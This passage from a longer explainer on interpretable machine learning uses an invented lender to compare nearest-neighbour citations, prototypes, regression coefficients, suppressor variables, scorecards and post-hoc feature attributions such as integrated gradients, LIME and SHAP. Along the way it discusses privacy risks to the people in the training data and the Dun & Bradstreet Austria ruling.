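
The premise that people can inspect the neighbours holds for the invented lender, whose files contain two numbers each. But Barceló and colleagues object that with hundreds or thousands of features, a reader can't tell how much each one matters. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) likewise considers neighbours a limited form of explanation, manageable only when there are few features. Even a short file can mislead a reader. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) describe a reader who sees two objects that are both red and round, and assumes that the colour made them similar when the model used the shape. They also report that people in user studies generally found similar examples more convincing than other explanations, which makes such a misreading more worrying because the reader has little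 reason to doubt it.

One remedy is to calculate which features mattered, which researchers have begun to do for nearest neighbours. Another is to state how the cases are alike, as people normally do when they argue from cases. *K-Nearest Neighbors* gives the example of an estate agent who prices a house from recent sales of homes with a similar floor area, number of rooms, style and school district. A seller who thinks the price is too low can object that one of those homes had no garden.

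Courts are stricter about this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered what a customer could find out about the automated credit score that had led a mobile phone operator to refuse her a contract. The judges cited an earlier judgment, *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, for the point that a national court may require personal data to be disclosed to it so that it can weigh the interests involved. They explained that this applied to the customer's case because her request might also expose other people's data or trade secrets. A lawyer who disagreed could try to distinguish the earlier case by showing that it differed in a relevant way.

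The lender could cite its cases in the same way: "We compared you with past borrowers on income and debt, counting both equally. The three closest to you all defaulted." This is far better than providing the three files alone, because it states the rule without which, on Hempel and Oppenheim's view, a resemblance explains nothing. It also gives the applicant something to dispute. The applicant might reply that D2 had just lost a job. The classifier has no feature for job loss, so it would refuse again, but a person reviewing the file could take it into account.

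Case-based reasoning, a long-standing approach in AI, leaves room for such corrections. Poché and colleagues summarise the cycle that Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described: retrieve the most similar cases, reuse the information in them, revise the solution to fit the new problem, and retain the result for next time. A doctor might recall a patient with the same symptoms and then lower the dose because the new patient is older. The lender's classifier retrieves three cases and reuses their outcomes by counting them, but it never revises the result or checks that the cases are close. For a customer with an income of 4 and a debt of 4, the nearest borrowers are R3, R1 and D3, at distances of 3.9, 5 and 5. All three distances are more than twice the original applicant's distance from the farthest of the eight cases, yet the classifier would approve the loan, and the letter would still describe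 these borrowers as "the three closest to you". Printing the distances would at least reveal the problem.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Instead of citing neighbours to one applicant at a time, the lender could also publish a summary of its whole file, made up of prototypes, which are cases that each represent many others. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone are rarely sufficient and that readers also need criticisms, cases that the prototypes fit badly.

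Their method, MMD-critic, needs a measure of similarity between any two cases. A common choice is e^(-distance²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk on the paper under the same title, sets out how the method works. It looks for the set of prototypes with the highest value of

2 × (average similarity between the prototypes and all cases) - (average similarity among the prototypes)

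The first part favours cases in crowded areas, and the second discourages near-duplicates. The criticisms are the cases whose average similarity to the whole file differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes. An extra term keeps the criticisms varied.

The formula selects R2 and D2 as the lender's two prototypes and R3 and D4 as its two criticisms. R3 repaid despite a high debt, and D4 defaulted despite a low one. These four loans are a fair summary of the eight, and the criticisms keep readers from concluding from the prototypes that debt leads to default.

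However, the prototypes summarise the data, and a classifier built from the same data may behave differently. If the lender gave each applicant the outcome of the closer prototype, it would refuse exactly those whose debt exceeds their income, as the logistic model does. The classifier with k = 3 has a different border and would approve someone with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.2, whose nearest cases are R3, D3 and R1, while the closer prototype would lead to a refusal. Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes without using the model.

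Such summaries are probably most useful to people who build or audit a model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. The criticisms for aeroplanes included many planes on white backgrounds, which suggested that most planes in the collection were in the sky. A developer would want to know this, because a classifier trained on those photographs might have learned to recognise sky.

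Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned a photograph of an animal to one of six groups. In the results Jitkrittum reproduces, participants were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, 55% with a random sample and 56% with all the images. But with only four participants, the gap between 87.5% and 75% may well be due to chance. The task also tested whether people had grasped what the groups looked like, which is easier than understanding why a model made a decision.

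### Other people's records

Every file the lender shows an applicant describes someone else. Anyone who knew roughly what D2 earned could recognise D2's record and learn that D2 had defaulted. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) calls attempts to extract private details from a cited neighbour "explanation linkage attacks".

With k = 3, an attacker could collect all eight of the lender's records by submitting three invented applications: one with R3's figures, one with D4's and one with average income and debt. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) carried out this kind of attack on models whose explanations cited the most influential training records rather than the nearest neighbours. When the data had many features, they recovered almost the entire dataset by steering each query away from records they had already seen. They found that members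 of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on training.

Limiting the number of queries per person may not be enough. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied counterfactual explanations, some of which were actual training records. It showed that an attacker with no access to the model needs only a collection of explanations issued to various users to infer whether a given person was in the training data. Roughly, if the explanations cluster unusually closely around a person's record, that person was probably in the data.

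Altering the cited cases protects people's privacy but weakens the explanation. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires an altered medical image to be intelligible, protect the patient, and keep the features that made it worth showing. The last two requirements conflict. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested a technique that makes each released record indistinguishable from at least one other. The technique protected sensitive details better in most cases, but it left far fewer valid explanations.

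The Austrian credit case was about the same conflict. According to Richard de la Tour's (2024) advisory opinion to the Court of Justice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the scoring company had told the customer that her rating was particularly high, although the phone operator had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert wanted her to receive at least 25 comparable profiles of other people, not anonymised, so that she could check whether the scoring company had followed the rule it described. The Court of Justice ruled that a company which believes the requested information contains other people's protected data must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the customer may see. The Vienna court that referred the case had already recognised that if only a judge sees such material, the customer may be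 unable to check it. An applicant told that three similar borrowers had defaulted would then have to trust the judge that they were similar.

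## Coefficients as an explanation

A lender that uses logistic regression can explain a refusal without referring to other borrowers' files. It can report the model's two coefficients, 1.5 for income and -1.5 for debt, although explaining what they mean is harder.

### Log-odds, odds and probability

The coefficient for income is the change in the log-odds of repayment when income rises by one unit and debt stays the same. Few people think in log-odds, so researchers often raise e to the power of the coefficient, which gives an odds ratio. Here e^1.5 is about 4.48, so each extra unit of income multiplies the odds of repayment by 4.48. *Noise Disturbances and Calls for Police Service in València (Spain)* interprets its coefficients this way, also holding the other variables constant. It is easy to change income on a form and leave debt the same, but in real life the two can change together.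 For example, someone who borrows to retrain for a better-paid job raises both.

An odds ratio of 4.48 doesn't mean "four and a half times as likely". The change in probability depends on where the customer starts:

| Income and debt | Probability of repayment | With one more unit of income | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 and 2 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| -0.2 and 0.4 (the applicant) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
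| 2 and 0 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.036 |

The odds go up by the same factor in each row, but the applicant's probability rises ten times as much as the others'. For small changes, the rise in probability per unit is the coefficient × p × (1 - p), which is largest when p is 0.5. "Four and a half times as likely" is nearly right only in the first row. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* explains why: when p is close to 0, 1 - p is close to 1, so the odds and the probability are almost equal. It also explains that the model works in log-odds because a straight line through probabilities would eventually go below 0 or above 1.

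### From coefficients to reasons

The coefficients are the same for every customer, but the applicant wants the reasons for one refusal. For that, the lender has to compare the applicant with a baseline:

contribution = coefficient × (applicant's value - comparison value)

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use this formula with the average as the comparison. The lender could equally use one of the borrowers who repaid:

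| Compared with | Score of that case | Income contributes | Debt contributes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average customer | 0 | -0.3 | -0.6 | -0.9 |
| R1 | 1.5 | -1.8 | -0.6 | -2.4 |
| R2 | 1.5 | -1.05 | -1.35 | -2.4 |
| R3 | 0.75 | -2.55 | +0.9 | -1.65 |

Debt is the main reason for the refusal if the comparison is the average customer, and income is the main reason if it is R1. R1 and R2 have identical scores, yet they give different main reasons. Next to R3, who owed more, the applicant's debt even counts in the applicant's favour. None of these rows is wrong. They answer different questions, as van Fraassen's contrast classes would lead one to expect, so a letter that gives debt as the main reason should also name the comparison. (The same goes for feature attributions for networks.)

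Chen and colleagues tested such contributions on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, using a logistic regression that predicted default. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution and reset them to the average one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster than under a rival ranking that shares credit among correlated features. But this result is almost guaranteed, because resetting a feature to its average removes exactly its contribution. The features also included age, which applicants cannot change.

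### Why the size of a coefficient can mislead

Units are the simplest problem. If one standard deviation of income is €10,000, a coefficient of 1.5 per standard deviation becomes 0.00015 per euro, and every prediction stays the same. There is a real case in *Variables Determining Higher Home Care Effectiveness in Patients with Chronic Cardiovascular Disease*, which fitted a model to 130 patients. Whether a nurse's visit left the carer feeling hopeful, a yes-or-no question, had a coefficient of 1.5. The carer's score for social relations had a coefficient of only 0.218, or an odds ratio of 1.24 per point. But that score runs from 4 to 20, and over the whole range the odds ratio is 32.6. (The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 334.)

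Standardising the features, as the lender did, makes such comparisons fairer, but the coefficients still depend on how the lender trained the model. Training usually includes a penalty on large coefficients, without which it would never finish on these eight loans. Suppose training minimises minus the log-probability of the recorded outcomes plus half the sum of the squared coefficients. The coefficients are then 1.31 for income and -0.59 for debt. With a tenth of that penalty, they are 3.19 and -1.98. Both models classify all eight loans correctly and refuse the applicant, but the change in penalty changes the main reason for the refusal. Measured against the average customer, the applicant's income contributes slightly more to the refusal than their debt in the first model (-0.26 against -0.24), while debt contributes more in the second (-0.79 against -0.64).

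Coefficients are even harder to interpret when features are correlated. If the lender recorded income before and after tax, the two standardised figures might be almost identical. Coefficients of 1.5 and 0, of 0.75 each, or of 3 and -1.5 would then produce almost the same scores, though the last pair would make take-home pay appear to count against people. In his article for KDnuggets, Lipton described a model for diagnosing diabetes in which one would expect sugar intake to have a positive weight. If the model also includes blood glucose, a much better predictor, the weight shifts to blood glucose, and features that should have positive weights can even get negative ones.

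Some penalties determine how correlated features share the weight. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. The elastic net also penalises the squared coefficients and spreads the weight more evenly. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso to predict it. When they ranked the genes by their contributions within the lasso, they found fewer of the 40 than when they used a ranking that shared credit among correlated genes. A biologist looking for causes would prefer the second ranking, although it credits genes that the model ignores.

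Coefficients also depend on which features the model leaves out. In Lipton's example, the association between flu and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A plausible reason is that people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine.

Leaving a feature out of a logistic regression changes the other coefficients, even if the feature is unrelated to them. *Importance of Participation in Major Life Areas Matters for Return to Work* acknowledges this limitation in its own results. Suppose that a secure job adds 2 to the log-odds of repayment and an insecure one subtracts 2, and that half the customers at every income level have each kind. Within either group, one unit of income adds 1.5. A lender that doesn't record job security sees only the average of the two groups' probabilities. At average income this is 0.5,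 and one unit higher it is (0.971 + 0.378) / 2 = 0.674, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.73. The income coefficient has roughly halved, even though income and job security are unrelated. Both coefficients are correct, 1.5 for customers with equally secure jobs and 0.73 for customers in general. *Synthesis of clinical prediction models under different sets of covariates* deals with the same problem in medicine, where researchers cannot simply pool coefficients from studies that recorded different features.

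### A useless feature with a full-sized weight

A suppressor variable is a stranger case, because here the coefficient is large, stable and correct, and the feature on its own says nothing about the outcome. Suppose the lender looks at applicants' bank balances. A balance depends partly on how well someone manages money, which predicts repayment, and partly on how recent their last payday was, which doesn't. Calling the useful part the signal and the rest noise, the lender has two features:

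x1 (balance) = signal + noise

x2 (recency of payday) = noise

| Applicant | Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | x1 - x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays, recent payday | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Defaults, recent payday | -1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | -1 |
| Repays, payday long ago | 1 | -2 | -1 | -2 | 1 |
| Defaults, payday long ago | -1 | -2 | -3 | -2 | -1 |

Payday (x2) alone does not help predict repayment, since each of its values goes with one repayment and one default. No cut-off on the balance alone classifies more than three of the four applicants correctly. With weights of 1 on the balance and -1 on payday, the noise cancels and the model classifies all four correctly, so payday has as much weight as the balance. For the applicant in the second row, compared with an average of zero on both features, the balance contributes +1 and payday -2. In its letter, the lender would give a recent payday as the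 only reason for the refusal.

A better letter would say, "Your balance is low for someone with such a recent payday." In Salmon's terms, the time since payday is irrelevant among applicants in general but relevant among applicants with the same balance. The reason is the combination of low balance and recent payday, which a list of separate contributions hides.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records brain activity plus a distracting signal such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distracting signal. They worried that a surgeon might rely on the weights to decide where to cut. In their next example, the useless sensor gets twice the weight of the useful one, so ignoring small weights would not rule it out.

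Penalties on the weights only partly solve the problem. In simulated recordings, the weights from ordinary least squares had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of activity. A penalty on absolute size raised this to 0.65, and a penalty on squares raised it to 0.76. The paper's own remedy, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, raised it to at least 0.96. Covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the loan table, it is the average of the feature multiplied by the model's output, x1 - x2. This gives (3 - 1 - 1 + 3) / 4 = 1 for the balance and (2 - 2 - 2 + 2) / 4 = 0 for payday.

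Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test. In their simplified formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some random variation. With the variation and the rate of diabetes that they assume, the best possible model is

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × glucose - 0.16 × carbohydrate - 43.7

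A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and a diabetic who ate none, so knowing about the breakfast helps to tell them apart. The coefficient is negative for this reason, not because a large breakfast protects anyone. Martin and Haufe point out that interpreting the coefficient correctly requires knowing what causes what. The same number could come from data in which the feature lowers the risk.

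### Faithful to the model or to the world

Most of the popular methods for explaining networks have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out by hand what several methods would produce for a linear model with one useful feature and one suppressor. Plain gradients are the model's weights. LIME, which imitates a model near one case with a simpler linear model, recovers roughly the same weights. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two other feature attribution methods, also credit the suppressor. The methods that gave it zero all took account of how the features vary together in the data.

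Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, using synthetic images for which they knew exactly which pixels were related to the outcome. Most of the methods they tried could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) generalises from such results. It argues that when people use feature scores to check models, make discoveries or choose where to intervene, they assume that a feature with a high score is related to the outcome. The usual tests of faithfulness do not catch the error, because they remove a feature and check whether the model gets worse, and the lender's model does get worse without payday. Simple models have the same problem, so the paper rejects the idea that linear models are automatically interpretable.

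One can reply that the weight correctly describes the model. If the applicant in the second row typed an earlier payday into the form, the score would rise by exactly the amount the coefficient implies. Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data", and recommend the former for someone who has been refused a loan. Critics of the usual methods accept part of this. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the covariance remedy to networks. They relate features to the model's output rather than the true outcome, because using the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model.

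The reply is right about the form, but if the applicant's payday really moved, the balance would move with it and x1 - x2 would stay the same. So the model's decisions do not depend on when anyone's payday is, even though it has a large weight on payday. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues say that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

This matters most for features such as age. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a loan model in which LIME highlights age, although the model only uses it to correct other features for the effects of age. A regulator might see the weight and suspect discrimination. If the lender then deleted age, the other features would go uncorrected, and the decisions would start to vary with age. The weight alone cannot show whether a model bases its decisions on age or removes age's influence from them.

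Martin and Haufe object to requiring that every important feature be related to the outcome by itself, because some features matter only in combination. If two features are each +1 or -1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it completely. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues add that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome, and that it is then unclear how much importance they should get. So the criticism doesn't provide a correct score for every feature, but it does show that a large coefficient can't be read as a fact about borrowers without further evidence.

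### Large linear models

In a 2015 article for KDnuggets, Lipton argued that large linear models may be no easier to interpret than deep networks, and his example of a linear model with a million features was part of that argument. A credit model might have 10,000 features, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If 4,900 count in an applicant's favour and 5,100 count against, the total is -2 and the lender refuses. A letter listing ten of the reasons for refusal would account for only -0.1 of the -51 that counted against the applicant.

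The features may also be obscure. Networks often work on raw data, such as pixels or words, while linear models tend to need features that engineers have combined and transformed. Lipton asked whether the choice might be between simple models with uninterpretable features and uninterpretable models with simple features. In the later paper, he separates three senses in which a model can be transparent: a person can work through the whole calculation, each part has an intuitive meaning, or we understand the training procedure. A linear model with too many features is not transparent in the first sense, and one with heavily engineered features is not transparent in the second. Linear models remain transparent in the third, since researchers can prove that training will reach a unique best solution but have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

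A linear model also keeps some other advantages. A coefficient applies to every customer, while a network's gradient may hold only near one case. Contributions in a linear model add up, so the lender could combine those of 300 features about late payments into a single exact figure. And a computer can answer questions about a linear model that no person could answer by reading it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if it takes less computation to answer questions about why a model in that class classified a case as it did. The paper proves that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense, assuming that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast method of solution).

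For example, suppose all 10,000 features are yes-or-no questions and the lender wants to know the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the applicant to get the loan. With a linear model, the lender can sort the answers by how much changing each one would raise the score, then count down from the largest gain until the score reaches zero. This method fails for a network, where the effect of one answer can depend on all the others. A person cannot read a large linear model, as Lipton argued, but can still use it to get exact answers to short questions.

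### Scorecards

Coefficients often reach loan officers and customers as points. To make a scorecard, a lender divides each feature into bands and gives each band a whole number of points. Adding up the points replaces the logistic formula. The invented lender might decide that 600 points stand for even odds and that every 20 points double the odds. One unit of log-odds is then worth 20 / ln 2, or 28.9 points, and one unit of income is worth 1.5 times that, or 43. Taking a typical value for each band and splitting the 600 points equally between the two features gives this card:

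| Standardised value | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Below -0.75 | 257 | 343 |
| -0.75 to -0.25 | 278 | 322 |
| -0.25 to 0.25 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 322 | 278 |
| Above 0.75 | 343 | 257 |

The applicant gets 300 points for income and 278 for debt. The total of 578 is below 600, so the lender refuses. Anyone can check this without understanding logarithms. The lender can also find reasons for the refusal by counting the points the applicant lost against the best band, which are 43 for income and 65 for debt. This compares the applicant with the best possible customer, though that isn't stated on the card. In the United States, lenders that used a credit score must disclose the key factors that counted against the applicant, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

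The card is a slightly different model from the formula behind it. If the applicant cut their debt from 0.4 to 0.24, they would score exactly 600 points on the card and get the loan, but the formula would still refuse them, with log-odds of -0.66. The card would also approve D4, who defaulted and whom the formula refuses. The points are therefore a faithful explanation if the lender decides by the card, but only an approximation if it decides by the formula and shows customers the card.

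Real scorecards can be more flexible than this one. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The models' features include bands for a customer's average account age, debt ratio and number of late payments. Because each band has its own coefficient, the points don't have to rise in equal steps.

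A table of points is also easy to exploit. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This gains them points without making them any better able to repay. He also notes that FICO and the credit bureau Experian suggest guides to raising one's score.

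## Feature scores calculated after the fact

A scorecard can list points for each band of debt because those points do not depend on income. The lender's network has no such list, since the effect of one more unit of debt on its output depends on both debt and income. But once the network has scored an applicant, the lender can divide that score among the features. Four widely used methods for doing this are gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values.

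### Gradients, at a point and along a line

A gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. For feature j of a model f, this rate is ∂f/∂x_j. In logistic regression, the rates for the log-odds are the coefficients. In the network, the rates at the applicant's figures are 1 for income and -4 for debt.

People who debug linear models often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the equivalent for a network, gradient times input, as a natural starting point. For the applicant, this method gives -0.2 for income and -1.6 for debt. The sum, -1.8, is twice the actual score of -0.9, because the rate of -4 holds only for debt above 0.3 and the method applies it to the whole 0.4.

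Gradients can also miss a contribution entirely. Suppose a customer's savings add to a score one for one, up to a maximum of one point. If the customer has savings of 2, the gradient with respect to savings is zero, even though the score would be one point lower with no savings.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead, averages the rates along a straight line from a baseline b to the case x:

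score of feature j = (x_j - b_j) × average of ∂f/∂x_j along the line from b to x

Take the average customer, at (0, 0), as the baseline. The rate for income is 1 all the way, so income scores -0.2 × 1 = -0.2. The rate for debt is -1 for the first three quarters of the line, until debt reaches 0.3, and -4 for the last quarter. That averages -1.75, so debt scores 0.4 × -1.75 = -0.7. The two scores add up to -0.9, exactly the difference between the applicant's output and the average customer's output of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. (It requires the gradient to exist along almost all of the line. For a customer whose income equals their debt, the line from the average customer runs along a crease in the network's output, where there is no gradient.)

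The baseline is supposed to represent the absence of a feature. For photographs, engineers often use a black image. A pixel that is already black then scores zero however the network uses it, because x_j - b_j is zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

The straight line is also a choice, since a path that changed debt first and income afterwards would also give scores that add up. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because no other single path always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to the straight line, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

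### A simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME needs no gradients and no access to the inside of the model. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, LIME creates many variations of one case, runs them all through the model, and fits a simple model g to the results. It chooses the g with the lowest value of

(sum of closeness × (f - g)² over the variations) + (penalty for the complexity of g)

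Closeness is typically calculated as e^(-distance²/σ²), so variations far from the case have little weight. LIME varies a text by removing words and a photograph by greying out patches.

For the loan network, suppose the weighted variations form a bell curve around the applicant. With enough of them and no penalty, the weights in g are the average gradients over that neighbourhood:

| Spread of the variations (standard deviation) | Weight on income | Weight on debt |
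|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | -3.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | -2.84 |
| 1 | 1.17 | -2.79 |

There is no single correct spread, because how much a feature matters depends on how large a change one has in mind. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Tim Miller. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. Hearing that it has three wings wouldn't change their mind, since it may have lost one, but hearing that it has two would suggest a fly.

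A rough explanation can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and labelled 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost always those about atheism. Even without exact weights, this was enough to show that the classifier would fail elsewhere.

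### Averaging over orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models of every kind under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. With M features in all,

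score of feature j = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! × (M - |S| - 1)! / M!] × [v(S with j) - v(S)]

This is less forbidding than it looks. One switches the features from the baseline's values to the applicant's one at a time, notes how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over every possible order. With R2, a borrower who repaid, as the baseline, there are two orders:

| Order | Network output | Income contributes | Debt contributes |
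|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 1.5, 0.45, -0.9 | -1.05 | -1.35 |
| Debt, then income | 1.5, -0.15, -0.9 | -0.75 | -1.65 |
| Average | | -0.9 | -1.5 |

With the average customer as the baseline, both orders give -0.2 and -0.7, the same as integrated gradients. The logistic model gave -0.3 and -0.6 for the same applicant, baseline and output. Those were also Shapley values, since for a linear model with independent features the Shapley formula reduces to the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. The scores correctly reflect that the two features contribute different amounts to the -0.9 total in each model.

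Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. The proof doesn't settle how to define v, the model's output when only some features are known, and there are several ways to do so. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over the values that the missing features might take, given the known ones. In practice, programs usually fill in the missing values from past cases as if the features were independent.

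If the lender fills in values from its eight old loans in this way, income scores -0.31 and debt -0.21. The eight borrowers' average income and average debt are both zero, so the lender could again write "compared with the average" in the letter, but the main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to income. Two of the eight borrowers have a debt of 1, to which the network applies a large extra penalty, so a debt of 0.4 looks moderate by comparison.

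| Method and comparison | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | -0.2 | -1.6 | -1.8 |
| Integrated gradients, average customer | -0.2 | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| Shapley values, average customer | -0.2 | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, R2 | -0.92 | -1.48 | -2.4 |
| Shapley values, R2 | -0.9 | -1.5 | -2.4 |
| Shapley values, all eight loans | -0.31 | -0.21 | -0.52 |

With thousands of features, there are too many orders to try them all. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead estimates the scores from a sample. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME, but with closeness weights chosen so that the estimates approach the Shapley values.

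### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

For photographs, researchers usually display feature scores as a heatmap that colours each pixel by its score. For years they judged methods partly by how convincing the heatmaps looked, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be misleading. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise over 95% of them. A heatmap that hardly changes in such tests cannot explain what the network learned.

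Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. Results for integrated gradients were mixed. In one example, a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers were given random weights, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the heatmap whatever the weights are.

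Later work made the verdicts less clear-cut. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it examined that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing is only a minimum requirement. For example, gradient times input responds to the loan network's weights but still gets the applicant's total wrong by a factor of two.

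### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to decide which method to believe. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them so differently that any agreement in the order could be due to chance. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP.

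Some of this is noise, because LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how far the scores moved when each method was rerun on the same input, then tested the effect of grouping numbers into bands. Banding moved KernelSHAP's score for age by more than the noise in all six conditions, but it did so for LIME's score in only two. It materially changed the SHAP scores in a large majority of cases, but changed the predicted class in no more than 5.8% and barely altered the features' order of importance. A lender that grouped its data this way would therefore report different scores to most applicants while changing few of its decisions.

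More data or longer runs will not remove the remaining disagreement between methods. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how methods treat features that act jointly and how they treat correlated features. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues, adapted here to loans, shows the effect of joint features. Suppose a lender scores couples by the lower of their two incomes. A couple with incomes of 1 and 3 scores 1 point higher than a couple who earn nothing. Integrated gradients credits the whole point to the lower earner, whose income sets the score all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Shapley values give each partner half, because the score rises only when the second income is added, whichever partner's it is. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Crediting the lower earner reflects that only they could raise the score by earning more,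 while splitting the credit reflects that losing either income would reduce the score to zero.

Feature scores also depend on how a method handles correlation. Suppose a model uses income after tax and ignores income before tax. A method that fills in missing values from correlated features gives both some of the credit, while one that treats features as independent gives the ignored feature none. The first is true to the data and the second is true to the model, which is the same choice that arises when interpreting coefficients. Suppressor variables also cause the same trouble for feature scores as they do for coefficients.

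### The same scores from opposite models

If debt scores -0.7, it is tempting to conclude that slightly less debt would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such conclusions are not safe in general. Consider two models that both add the applicant's income to a score for debt:

| Debt | Score for debt, model A | Score for debt, model B |
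|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | -0.3 | -1.1 |
| 0.4 (the applicant) | -0.7 | -0.7 |
| 0.5 | -1.1 | -0.3 |

The scores are linear between these points. With the average customer as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give -0.2 for income and -0.7 for debt in both models. However, slightly less debt helps the applicant under model A, while slightly more debt helps under model B.

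The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The method's scores add up to the difference between the case's output and the baseline's. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP meet both requirements.
- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
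- The class of models is rich enough to contain every model that behaves in the specified way inside that neighbourhood and follows straight pieces outside it. Moderately large networks qualify, but linear models do not.

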